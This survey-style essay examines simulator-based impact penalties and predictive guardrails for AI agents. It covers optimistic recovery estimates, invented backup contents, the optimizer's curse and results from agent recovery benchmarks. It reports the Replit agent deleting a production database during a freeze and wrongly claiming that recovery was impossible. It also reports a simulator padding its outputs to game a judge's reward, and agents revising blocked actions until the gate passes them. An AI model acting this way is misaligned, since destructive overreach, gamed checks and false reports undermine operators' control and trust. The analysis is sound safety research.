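The same optimism shrinks the attainable-utility penalty by pushing the value of every goal towards its maximum. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to answer customers' questions from their records, with a value from 0 to 1. Its true value is 0.9 if the agent does nothing and 0.3 after the deletion, so the change is 0.6. If the simulator moves each value 80% of the way to 1, they become 0.98 and 0.86, and the change is only 0.12.

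In general, if optimism replaces each value v with v + c(1 − v), where c is between 0 and 1, the difference between two values v and w becomes

(1 − c) · (v − w)

When c is 0.8, every change shrinks to a fifth of its true size. The scale has also increased, so dividing by it makes the score slightly smaller still.

Optimism about recovery shrinks only the damage that somebody would have to repair, so the designer can't correct for it simply by lowering the threshold, as they could if every change shrank by the same factor. For example, a command that makes the server a little slower might have a true penalty of 0.1, which the simulator could get right. The deletion in the five-step example has a true loss of 0.67 but a simulated loss of 0.14, so the two commands would look almost equally harmless.

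### Invented contents for lost data

If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, the first recovery step can't succeed, and the true loss is 1. A simulator might still predict a successful recovery from a backup that doesn't exist. This example is inferred from how simulators work, since nobody appears to have tested it directly.

Suppose an agent has deleted `customers.csv`, and the designer simulates an attempt to recover it. The simulator has no information about what the backup directory contains, but when asked to list it, the simulator prints a file dated last night because backup directories usually contain one. The simulated copy command prints nothing, as a successful copy normally would. When asked for the first ten rows, the simulator prints ten names and email addresses in the right format. The final check can't compare these rows with the originals, which no longer exist anywhere,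 so the file looks restored and the calculated loss is close to zero.

Some simulators are allowed to invent content in certain cases. Under its prompt, the simulator that Long and colleagues built must not invent files or values without support. But when the real environment would reveal existing content that the simulator can't determine, it must "produce plausible content in the observed format" and record this as an uncertainty. An impact penalty computed only from the printed output would miss the recorded uncertainty and count the invented content as real.

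*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes invented records as the main failure of tool simulators that have only a prompt and no tracked state. These simulators refer to accounts that don't exist or make up transaction amounts, and their later replies build on the invention. In a simulated recovery, one invented backup could make the remaining steps succeed almost automatically, since the agent can copy and read a file that the simulator treats as real.

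A simulator might invent a backup even if its prompt says that there isn't one. In EnvSimBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly refused to complete an unfinished task. Liu and colleagues say the most likely cause was that it relied on its general knowledge of task-management software instead of the prompt. A simulator that assumes every company has backups could make the opposite error and let a restore succeed when it should fail.

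Accuracy tests may not detect invented contents. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) instructs its judge to check whether a prediction gets the effect of an action right, without requiring details that only the action would reveal. The judge should still reject a prediction that a restoration succeeded when it failed. But if the restoration worked, a prediction with made-up customers would count as correct.

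Printing the old contents can be correct. If the agent displayed the whole file earlier in the session, its text is still in the transcript, and the agent can write it back.

### Lost information, costly repair and outside effects

*Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action exactly undoes it. It also distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always roll back by removing the latest text, from the outside world, which often can't be rolled back. A simulator's world consists of text, so the simulator can restore a file just by writing a sentence.

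A deletion on a real machine loses information if everything the agent can still consult would be the same for two different original databases, because the agent then can't tell which one to recreate. The reachability formula can miss this kind of loss even with a perfect simulator. It takes the maximum over all policies, including one that happens to type the lost records back in. No real agent could identify that policy, but the formula requires only that it exist. This wasn't a problem for the vases, because no action in those gridworlds mends a vase. For an agent that can write any text to a file, the designer has to restrict the maximum to policies the agent could choose from the information it still has.

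Other damage can be repaired, but only with a lot of work. If the company has paper copies of its orders, staff could re-enter them over several weeks. With γ set to 1, the formula counts this as no loss if the re-entry is certain to succeed. With γ at 0.99, a certain recovery has a reachability of about 0.95 if it takes five steps and 0.007 if it takes 500. But a simulator can reduce several weeks of typing to one sentence, "staff re-enter the orders", and a designer who counts that as one step gets a reachability of 0.99.

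Some effects happen outside the machine. An agent can delete a sent email from its own outbox, but the recipient still has it. If the state description covers only the company's server, the penalty for sending the email will be almost zero even if the simulator predicts the server perfectly. Snapshot tools like those *AgentRewind* (2026) reviews can restore files and running programs, but they can't take back a message.

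*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into four classes before an agent runs them: those that allow exact restoration, those that allow only compensation (such as a refund for a mistaken charge), those where recovery is difficult, and those with irreversible effects. It argues that the existence of an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. A credible claim that something can be restored needs:

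- the relevant earlier state
- the authority to restore it
- a recovery method that somebody has verified
- protection for work done since
- a boundary that excludes irreversible effects outside the system

Simulators could easily overlook the loss of work done after the last backup. If a company's database is deleted and the company restores last night's backup at five in the afternoon, it gets the database back but loses the day's orders. A simulator that outputs "database restored" has predicted the wrong state, because the company would still have those orders if the database had not been deleted.

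*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that a restored state can look correct even though the agent has carried out an external action twice, such as charging a customer. The survey also found no shared benchmark on which researchers had compared these recovery methods.

### Tests of agents that try to recover

Recent tests measure whether agents can undo mistakes. They don't include simulators' predictions of the result, so they can show that recovery is often difficult but not that simulators predict it will be easy.

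Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. They replayed successful runs to an intermediate point and made the agent take a wrong turn. They then either let the agent carry on as usual or explicitly told it to return to the earlier point.

Bang and colleagues required more than a matching screenshot to count a recovery, because a hidden settings file can change while the screen stays the same. They also replayed the remaining actions of the original run from the restored state and checked that the task still succeeded. A simulated recovery usually lacks such a check, because there is only predicted text to inspect.

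EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average without being told to, even with only one step to undo. Explicit instructions raised the agents' success by about 18 percentage points on average, but recovery remained unreliable. That low rate without instructions therefore mostly reflects agents that didn't try to go back, and it would be a poor estimate of how often deliberate recovery works.

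In one of the paper's examples, an agent wrongly assumed that a recovery had worked. It was supposed to return to a state with a font menu open, but a terminal window covered the screen instead. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still there. Bang and colleagues describe this as one of two common patterns but don't say how often it occurred.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault in which a server makes a change but its confirmation never reaches the agent. If the agent repeats the request, it may send the same payment twice. Two small open models completed 83.54% of the test runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they finished correctly, without duplicates, in only 46.72% of the runs they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, managed only 21% and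 22%.

Most of this gap for the commercial models depended on how the servers handled repeated requests. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise and ignore them, the same two models recovered in 97.24% of cases. A simulator can't work out the chance of recovery from the command alone, because that chance also depends on how the server treats duplicates.

Changes interrupted halfway were harder to repair. On the four workflows where Sah and colleagues could test this, three of the four recovery methods never worked. The fourth, which checked the current state before retrying, worked in 25.89% of cases, and all of those successes came from one workflow. UndoBench did not test restoring deleted data, but an interrupted restoration could leave a database similarly half-finished.

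Agents often recover from ordinary mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had already recovered from the earlier one. The agent also recovered from the later error in 56.8% of these pairs, and in 76.0% of those where both errors were of the same type. These were errors in carrying out a task, where the agent can often try something else. A model that learned about recovery from such cases could easily overestimate the chance of recovering a deleted database.

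A rollback can also work as designed and still restore the wrong state. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a run in a simulated household where an agent couldn't clean an object because it was already holding a hand towel. The early rollbacks undid the failed cleaning attempt but returned the agent to a point where it still held the towel. A company would have the same problem if it restored a backup made after its database became corrupted.

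### Learned measures of reversibility

Researchers have also tried to learn reversibility from recorded experience instead of simulating a recovery. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to assign each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. The network learns to make the average of

h(s_{t+1}) − h(s_t)

as large as possible, where s_t is the state at time t, while a further term keeps h from growing without limit. If an agent moves back and forth between two states equally often, h can't rise in both directions, so it stays level. If a change happens often and its reverse almost never does, h rises. The agent's reward then becomes

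r − β · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and r and β are the task reward and penalty weight, as before.

Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on an agent that moved at random in a grid with vases. The value of h stayed level as the agent walked about but rose by roughly the same amount whenever it broke a vase. In Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. The method doesn't need a baseline or a prediction of repairs, so a simulator's overly favorable assumptions about backups wouldn't affect it.

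But h depends on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues point out that if the recordings came from an expert in repairing broken pottery, broken vases might look like an early stage of intact ones. They avoided this by using random behaviour, which isn't an option on a live server. Recordings of skilled administrators could make deletions look easy to undo, because administrators often have backups.

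The network can also learn the wrong signal. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, h partly followed the clock. Files on a server also tend to accumulate over time, so h might rise as the disk fills up. A deletion would then lower h, and the formula would not penalize it. Two states can also have the same h with no route between them, so equal values don't prove that the agent can get from one to the other.

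Grinsztajn and colleagues took a related approach in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, their estimator learns to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the estimator misses reversals that take longer than a fixed window of time. It also objects to using a single threshold for every situation. A database that takes a day to restore might therefore look permanently lost, which would make the penalty too high rather than too low, as it is when recovery is assumed too optimistically.

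### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database and then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he couldn't recover it. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the database during a freeze on changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a 19 July post in which Lemkin said the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune says he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported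 that he could not roll back the changes, but also that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

The agent's mistake may have been understandable. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, which says a rollback includes "any database changes" but describes it as affecting the development environment. The lost data was in the production database. Masad announced afterwards that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, which suggests they hadn't been fully separate before.

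The case shows that a language model can be too pessimistic about recovery. A simulator that made this mistake would put the chance of recovery at 0 when it was actually high, and would penalize the deletion far too heavily. The case doesn't show how often this happens, and the claim came from an agent describing its own action, not from a simulator.

The timing may also have mattered, though this is speculation. Replit's agent gave its opinion after the deletion, while confessing the catastrophe to an angry user. If the PocketOS agent's own explanation is accurate, it guessed beforehand that its deletion would affect only the test setup. A designer needs the estimate before the command runs, when nothing in the conversation yet suggests a problem.

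## What happens when an agent acts on the score

An agent that can propose several commands may run the one with the lowest simulated impact score. A command can score lowest because it does little damage or because the simulator underestimated the damage, and usually both are part of the reason. So the commands an agent runs can have scores that are too low on average, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero over all the commands the agent proposed.

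### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. An agent that uses penalties picks the action with the lowest estimated penalty instead, so we should expect that action to do more damage than estimated.

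Suppose an agent has ten ways to free disk space, and each has a true penalty of 0.05. The simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Among ten equal options, the best-looking estimate is off by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, according to the figures from Smith and Winkler's paper that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The lowest score is therefore, on average,

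0.05 − 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.019

The agent appears to have found a command with less than half the impact of the others, but all ten do the same damage. The effect grows with the number of commands:

| Commands proposed | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one scores below 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.039 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.033 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.027 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.019 | 82% |

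The last column also applies to an agent that submits one command at a time and revises it until a version passes a threshold of 0.03. The guardrails that Zhao and colleagues tested work this way.

Ben-Haim's notes include a short proof that doesn't depend on normal errors. Adapted to penalties, let s be a command's score and d its true penalty. Let c be the command with the lowest score and b the command with the lowest true penalty. Then s_c is no higher than s_b, and d_c is no lower than d_b, so

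s_c − d_c ≤ s_b − d_b

The right-hand side is the simulator's error on b. If the scores are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the error on the chosen command averages zero or less.

Ten equal penalties are close to the worst case. If one command is much safer than the rest, the agent will usually choose it, and its score is not especially likely to be too low. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their simulation results for this effect. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the original 0.22. It falls to 0.07 when the options are three standard deviations apart. For commands with true penalties of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 and the same errors as before, the chosen command's score would be about 0.011 too low on average.

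Shared errors also reduce the selection bias. If the ten errors have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the bias halves and the lowest score averages about 0.035. But if the shared error is an omission, such as a backup job that all ten commands stop and the simulator leaves out, all ten scores are too low before the agent chooses a command.

The example also assumes that errors in the score average zero. But random errors in the estimated value of each goal push scores up, which counteracts the optimizer's curse, and either effect could be larger.

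### Thresholds and unfamiliar commands

A threshold selects in the same way even if the agent never compares scores. Suppose an agent runs only commands that score below 0.03, and a hundred commands each have a true penalty of 0.05 and the same errors. About 16 of them will run, with an average score of about 0.02. The simulator appears unbiased if the designer checks it on all hundred commands, but its scores for the commands that ran are too low by about 0.03 on average. Tests on a fixed set of recorded actions, such as EnvSimBench, therefore can't show how large the errors will be once an agent acts on the score.

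Selection also favours commands that the simulator has little information about, because its errors on them are larger. Suppose a familiar command has a true penalty of 0.04 and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 0.005. A script private to the company has a true penalty of 0.06 and an error standard deviation of 0.03. With the threshold at 0.03, the familiar command passes 2.3% of the time and the script 16%, although the script does more damage. If the agent instead picks the command with the lower score, it picks the script about a quarter of the time.

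This depends on where the threshold is. With a threshold of 0.07, the familiar command almost always passes, while the script passes only 63% of the time. Uncertainty makes a command more likely to pass only if its true penalty is above the threshold, but those are the commands the gate is meant to stop.

The same bias can arise inside a single score. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, discusses decision trees, in which a person chooses at some branches and chance decides at others. Someone who picks the best-looking option at each choice and then averages those estimates will overestimate the value of the whole tree. Reachability has this structure, because computing it involves choosing the best action at every step and averaging over what might follow.

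For example, suppose there are three ways to restore a deleted database, each would work 30% of the time, and the agent has time to try only one. If the simulator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the three estimates will average 38.5%. The loss from the deletion then appears to be 0.615 instead of 0.7. As with any assumed recovery, the prediction for inaction has no matching error to cancel this one. Even a simulator with no optimistic bias can therefore make lost data look easier to recover than it is.

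### Longer plans

If a simulator omits a change at one step of a plan, that change is also missing from the state it uses at every later step. Suppose the fourth command moves a configuration file, which stops the nightly backup, but the simulator's output doesn't show that the backup has stopped. The twelfth command then deletes some local files on the assumption that tonight's backup will contain them. Given the state the simulator describes, it may be reasonable to predict that the files can be recovered, but on the real machine they are permanently lost.

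If 2% of steps contain an omission, and the omissions are independent, a 20-step plan is free of them with probability

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Suppose a simulator omits a change in 2% of its predictions. A plan with 20 predictions then contains 0.4 omissions on average, but 3.4 of the predictions start from a state that is already wrong. The models in EnvSimBench had error rates far above 2% on calls that changed the state, though many commands in a real plan only read files.

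Many of these errors will cancel out in a comparison between acting and not acting. An agent that runs one command at a time and reads the real output can correct some of the others as it goes, but it won't notice a backup job that stopped silently.

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on short and long horizons. The models correctly picked the real next state of a web page from two similar candidates 77% to 86% of the time. When they wrote a whole plan for a task, only 50% to 65% of the plans matched the steps in a tutorial for that website or program. With a relevant tutorial to read, the figures rose to 85% to 95%.

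These two tests aren't really comparable. Guessing gets half of the two-way choices right, while the plans had to pass evaluation by another language model, and there were only 40 plans. Writing a plan is also a different task from predicting what a given plan would do. In an experiment closer to the question, Mei and colleagues had agents simulate one to four steps ahead before choosing an action. Without tutorials, agents completed more tasks when they simulated two steps instead of one, but fewer when they simulated more than two. With tutorials, the decline began after three steps. Recovering the deleted database in the earlier example took five steps.

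More direct evidence comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who ran agents inside a simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. The simulator was a small language model trained on recordings from text games and a mock online shop. In one of the games, TextWorld, the simulated success rates were too high. Seven agents succeeded in an average of 99.9% of their simulated runs, but the same actions succeeded only 91.6% of the time in the actual game. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 100% and 69.4%.

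The pattern doesn't hold in the other environments. In a game about science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 45.6% of simulated runs and in 58.0% when the actions were replayed. In the shop, the averages were 21.8% in simulation and 20.1% on replay, while agents working in the actual shop from the start reached 30.2%. The simulator handled searches badly because it lacked information about what the shop sold. When Li and colleagues gave it real search results to start from, GPT-4o's replayed success rose from 56% to nearly 100% of its normal rate. Much of the drift in the shop seems to have come from this missing information, and the drift didn't consistently favour success. All these figures measure whether the agent finished its task, so they don't measure how many side effects were missing from the simulated runs.

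### A test of predictive guardrails

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when agents act on predictions of risk. One set of tasks consisted of digital workflows, with rules about which tools and data an agent may use and where information may go. The other consisted of household tasks in a simulated home, such as cleaning an electric fan. Four models acted as agents, under three arrangements:

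- No prediction, so that the agent relied on its own judgement and the environment's ordinary permissions
- An optional prediction, which the agent could ask for and was free to ignore
- A gate, which checked actions before they ran and sent risky ones back for revision

By default, the same model acted and made the predictions. In the table, workflow safety is a score out of 100 for following the rules, and safe success is the percentage of household runs confirmed to have both completed the task and passed the safety checks.

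| Agent | Workflow safety, no prediction | Optional | Gate | Safe success at home, no prediction | Optional | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate raised workflow safety for all four agents. In the home, it helped Gemini a lot, but GLM did worse with it and the other two changed little. The gate reduced workflow task completion for three of the four agents, with the largest drop for GLM, from 85.7 to 77.3. On average, a workflow used more than six times as many tokens with the gate as without it.

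Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Qwen3.5-27B was also the agent in two further comparisons, with Gemini or DeepSeek making the predictions. Across all three, it scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 without any prediction, so a difference of two points between arrangements doesn't mean much. The optional prediction lowered Qwen's workflow safety in all three comparisons, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

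Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using seven models and recordings of earlier runs. Each model had to predict whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a rule. Models often missed many of the risky actions but still had high overall accuracy, because most actions were safe. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 90% accurate.

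Several models missed more risks when those risks lay beyond the current action, although detection declined unevenly. Simulating the intervening steps didn't reliably help. At the longest horizon, with the full rules in its prompt, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate overall when it went step by step than when it answered directly, but it caught fewer of the risks. The task is difficult partly because a model looking five actions ahead also has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime. An impact penalty with inaction rollouts avoids that particular problem, since the agent is idle in both branches.

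A missed risk in these tests is different from an understated impact penalty, because the risk labels concern broken rules and the penalty measures changes. An agent can break a rule by reading a confidential file without changing anything, or it can permanently delete a folder that no rule protects. A simulator that overlooks the consequences of an action could still produce both errors.

### Corrupted and reassuring predictions

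Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by replacing the gate's explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's workflow safety rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety gains don't have to come from valid predictions.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because four of the five corruptions left the gate's verdict intact. The agent read nonsense about why the gate had blocked an action, but the gate still blocked the actions that the predictor had judged risky. The fifth corruption reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions the predictor had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. Task completion then fell to 13.7 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemini, while workflow safety rose to 90.1 and 100, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. A designer who looks only at how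 much damage an agent caused could likewise credit an impact score's accuracy for a result that came from blocking nearly everything.

In another variant, the gate used the real result of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Workflow safety was 84.7 for Qwen and 73.8 for GLM, about the same as with predictions, but for Gemini it rose from 72.2 to 82.4. So inaccurate predictions don't seem to have been the main limit on safety for Qwen and GLM.

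The paper also describes individual runs in which an agent treated a zero-risk forecast as permission to act. In one, the agent asked for a prediction before submitting a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The predictor predicted no violations, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. In a similar run, the agent published a document after a zero-risk forecast, but its earlier checks already supported publishing and the evaluator found nothing wrong. These selected examples don't show how often false reassurance leads to harm.

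A household run shows how the gate can block an action and then allow it on a later attempt. The agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour and returned advice to switch off the strip, but this strip had no switch. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the predictor gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the gate's limit of 0.7, although its output still described the strip as live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

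### Agents that ignore or misread predictions

When using the simulator was optional, Zhao and colleagues' agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of the workflows and in at most 16% of the household runs. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues found similarly low use in several of the nine models they tested on games, navigation and robot tasks. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of runs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%, but Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every run.

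In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were right. Access to it still lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models. Two improved slightly, and one stayed the same. When Qian and colleagues made the agents simulate before every action, average success fell on every task. The agents often replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulation's results. Runs with more simulator calls also tended to fail more often, but that may only be because agents call the simulator more on hard problems.

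Qian and colleagues also noticed that when agents answered questions about images using a video generator as the simulator, they tended to guess an answer and simulate only that guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture of the wrong answer, which made the agent more confident. A shell agent might do something similar if it wrote the simulator's prompt itself and described its command as "clearing the cache".

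A designer can avoid most of these problems by computing the impact score automatically and using it to gate actions, since the agent then doesn't have to request or interpret the score. But the agent still decides what to propose after the gate blocks an action.

### An imperfect score or none

A defender of simulated impact scores can accept all of this and still argue that a score that catches some damage is better than none. In the example with a hundred harmful commands, the threshold stopped 84 that the agent could otherwise have run.

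Li and colleagues' results support this reply. In their mock shop, checking out ends the task and the agent can't reverse it. They had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. This raised task success for all seven agents, whatever the limit on the number of checks. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. Because the checkout was irreversible and the simulator was far from perfect, this is close to the case the defender has in mind. But the simulator only had to predict whether the agent had bought the right thing, not what else the purchase might affect.

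More checks weren't always better, and GPT-4-turbo fell back to 25.6% when allowed up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the context in which the agent acts and makes the simulations less reliable. The optimizer's curse may also contribute, since an agent with 50 attempts has more chances to get a mistaken approval, but nobody has tested this.

Zhao and colleagues' results support the reply when a gate enforces the prediction and the task is a digital workflow, the setting most like a shell. They count against it when the agent only receives the prediction, at least for Qwen, and the results on household tasks are mixed. The comparison is fair for this purpose because the agents without predictions kept their ordinary permissions and their own caution, so the gate was added to other safeguards.

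A designer may introduce a score in order to remove a safeguard. Suppose a person reviews every deletion and catches 90 of 100 harmful ones, and the company then has them review only the deletions with a high score. If the score flags 60 of the harmful deletions and the reviewer still catches 90% of the harmful ones they see, the reviewer stops 54 and 46 go through, compared with 10 before. Unless the reviewer became more careful with fewer cases to read, the score would have to flag every harmful deletion just to match the old arrangement.

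## Corrections and their costs

An impact score has to become more accurate before it can take over part of a reviewer's work. Researchers have tried several corrections that could help, but they used them to train agents, test code changes or enforce safety rules. Nobody appears to have tried them on an impact penalty, so the effects on the penalty described below are inferences.

### Asking for failures

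A simulator that normally describes the most likely outcome may still be able to describe a failure when asked. Ruan, Dong and colleagues tried this in 2023 with ToolEmu (*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*), which used GPT-4 to simulate an agent's tools. An adversarial version also told GPT-4 to set up conditions in which the agent was likely to cause harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen.

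*Qwen-AgentWorld* lets a developer specify failures in detail. One sample prompt describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, where a large package should finish downloading and then fail while unpacking. The output of later commands must show a full disk and the downloaded file still in the cache. Other instructions specify occasional API errors or batch operations that partly fail.

The Qwen Team found that such instructions made simulated training more useful. An agent trained without them fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in 32 applications, while an agent trained with them reached 36.1. The instructions also specified reply formats and the final state that counted as success, so the failures alone may not explain the gain. The scores measure how well the agents performed after training, not how accurately the simulator predicted real failures.

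Asking the simulator for a failure shows what could happen but not how likely it is. In the clean-up example, an ordinary prediction gives a penalty of 0.01 and a requested failure gives 0.6. Using 0.6 as the score would block every command for which the simulator can generate a disastrous outcome. To combine the two penalties, the designer needs the probability of failure, p. A rough estimate is enough, because the command should pass only if p is below about 3.4%. Requested failures are more useful for finding things to check. For example, if the simulator's output indicates that the path variable might be empty, a program can check whether it is.

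The wording of the request also matters. A simulator asked for a failure may return "permission denied", which changes nothing, and the request doesn't call for any mention of photographs that a successful clean-up command would delete. It would be better to ask what else the command could delete or stop, even if it succeeds.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model predict risks before every action. In the paper's motivating example, an agent changes the system's version of Python to get a project running. The project runs, but the package manager and other services that need the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

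The model receives the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and, separately, the effect on the rest of the task, including whether the action creates an irreversible obstacle. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. It then identifies the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts them into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

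On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks. But another language model judged compliance, and most of the tasks involved immediate risks. On the tasks with delayed risks, the agent already complied 93.2% of the time without a guardrail. SafePred raised this to 100%, and so did a general safety prompt, although that prompt cut task success from 22.7% to 2.3%.

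SafePred also flagged 4.5% of safe steps in recorded WASP runs. If such errors are independent, a harmless task of 20 steps has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm here leads to another attempt and doesn't end the task. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models caused more trouble because they often treated reasonable exploration as dangerous. The method also depends on the list of policies, so it could still miss the loss of a backup if no policy covers it.

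### Training on executed failures

Asking a simulator for failures helps only if it can work out what would go wrong. A developer can train it to do this on programs or commands that someone has run, including those that failed.

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine learning program would print, given its code, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit. The training set contained 497,056 programs written by agents, of which 52.3% had crashed and 7.0% had run out of time. Ko and colleagues kept the failed programs because a simulator trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs.

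The simulator's first token gives the type of error, chosen from 82 options that include "none". A designer can read each option's probability directly, which avoids the distortion from a low temperature and the noise from a small number of samples.

Ko and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that they prompted but did not train this way. The table covers 1,700 programs that were not in the training set.

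| Actual outcome | Correct output, MLE-World | Correct output, DeepSeek | Correct error type, MLE-World | Correct error type, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 86.8% | 35.6% | 95.6% | 59.6% |
| Crash | 76.0% | 46.7% | 83.7% | 58.8% |
| Timeout or interruption | 46.1% | 1.6% | 61.7% | 21.0% |

Training improved accuracy on every kind of outcome. The trained simulator is still less accurate on crashes than on clean runs, but this doesn't prove that it is optimistic, since it can also get a crash wrong by naming the wrong error. DeepSeek wasn't biased towards success. It correctly predicted "none" for only 59.6% of the clean runs. Most of its other answers for those runs must have contained invented errors, though a few were incomplete.

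Some failures remain hard to predict because their causes aren't in the input. The trained simulator identified every syntax error, which is visible in the code, but did much worse on timeouts, which depend on how fast the program runs. Ko and colleagues also removed runs that failed because of network faults, busy graphics processors or a shortage of memory on the host machine. Removing them makes sense for judging a program, but a designer of an impact penalty should keep them, because the penalty should account for events such as a network fault in the middle of a migration on a live server.

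The test programs were new, but they belonged to 17 tasks that the simulator had seen in training. On three unfamiliar tasks, it got 53.3% of outputs right, compared with DeepSeek's 42.1%. The improvement on a company's private scripts would probably be closer to this smaller one. Training took 43 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, in addition to running all the programs. For destructive commands, a developer would also have to build many disposable machines to run them on.

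A training set with many failures can make a simulator expect too many of them. If the failures in training are of the same kinds as those in real use, the designer can correct the predicted odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of success:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (real odds ÷ training odds)

Suppose half the training runs failed, but only 5% of real runs do. If the simulator predicts a 30% chance that the clean-up script will fail, correcting for this difference lowers the chance to about 2.2%. The score falls from 0.187 to 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 no longer blocks the command.

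Training can also make a simulator too optimistic, through either the reward or the examples. The Qwen Team based part of its simulator's reward on scores from a language-model judge, and the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on checks by ordinary programs and instructing the judge to require exact matches for fixed content. EnvSimBench's specialised simulator, whose training data contained no failed calls, also gave unwarranted success messages.

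A simulator that predicts only a program's output can miss damage that occurs elsewhere. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict which other components a code change will break, even when the changed program passes its own tests. To collect examples, the researchers restore a system to a saved state, make one change, run the checks on other components and record what fails. They then repeat this from the same state with a different change, so any difference in the damage must come from the change.

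The usual alternative is a dependency graph, a map of which components use which others. The simplest way to predict from it is to assume that a change breaks everything that depends on the changed part. Su and colleagues compared this method with a trained model on 90 changes to synthetic systems, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses real breakages or predicts false ones. The graph scored 0.431 and the trained model averaged 0.571. The graph was better where it contained the relevant dependency, but it lacked the links behind 34.8% of the breakages. The model did better on those, so a designer has good reason to use both.

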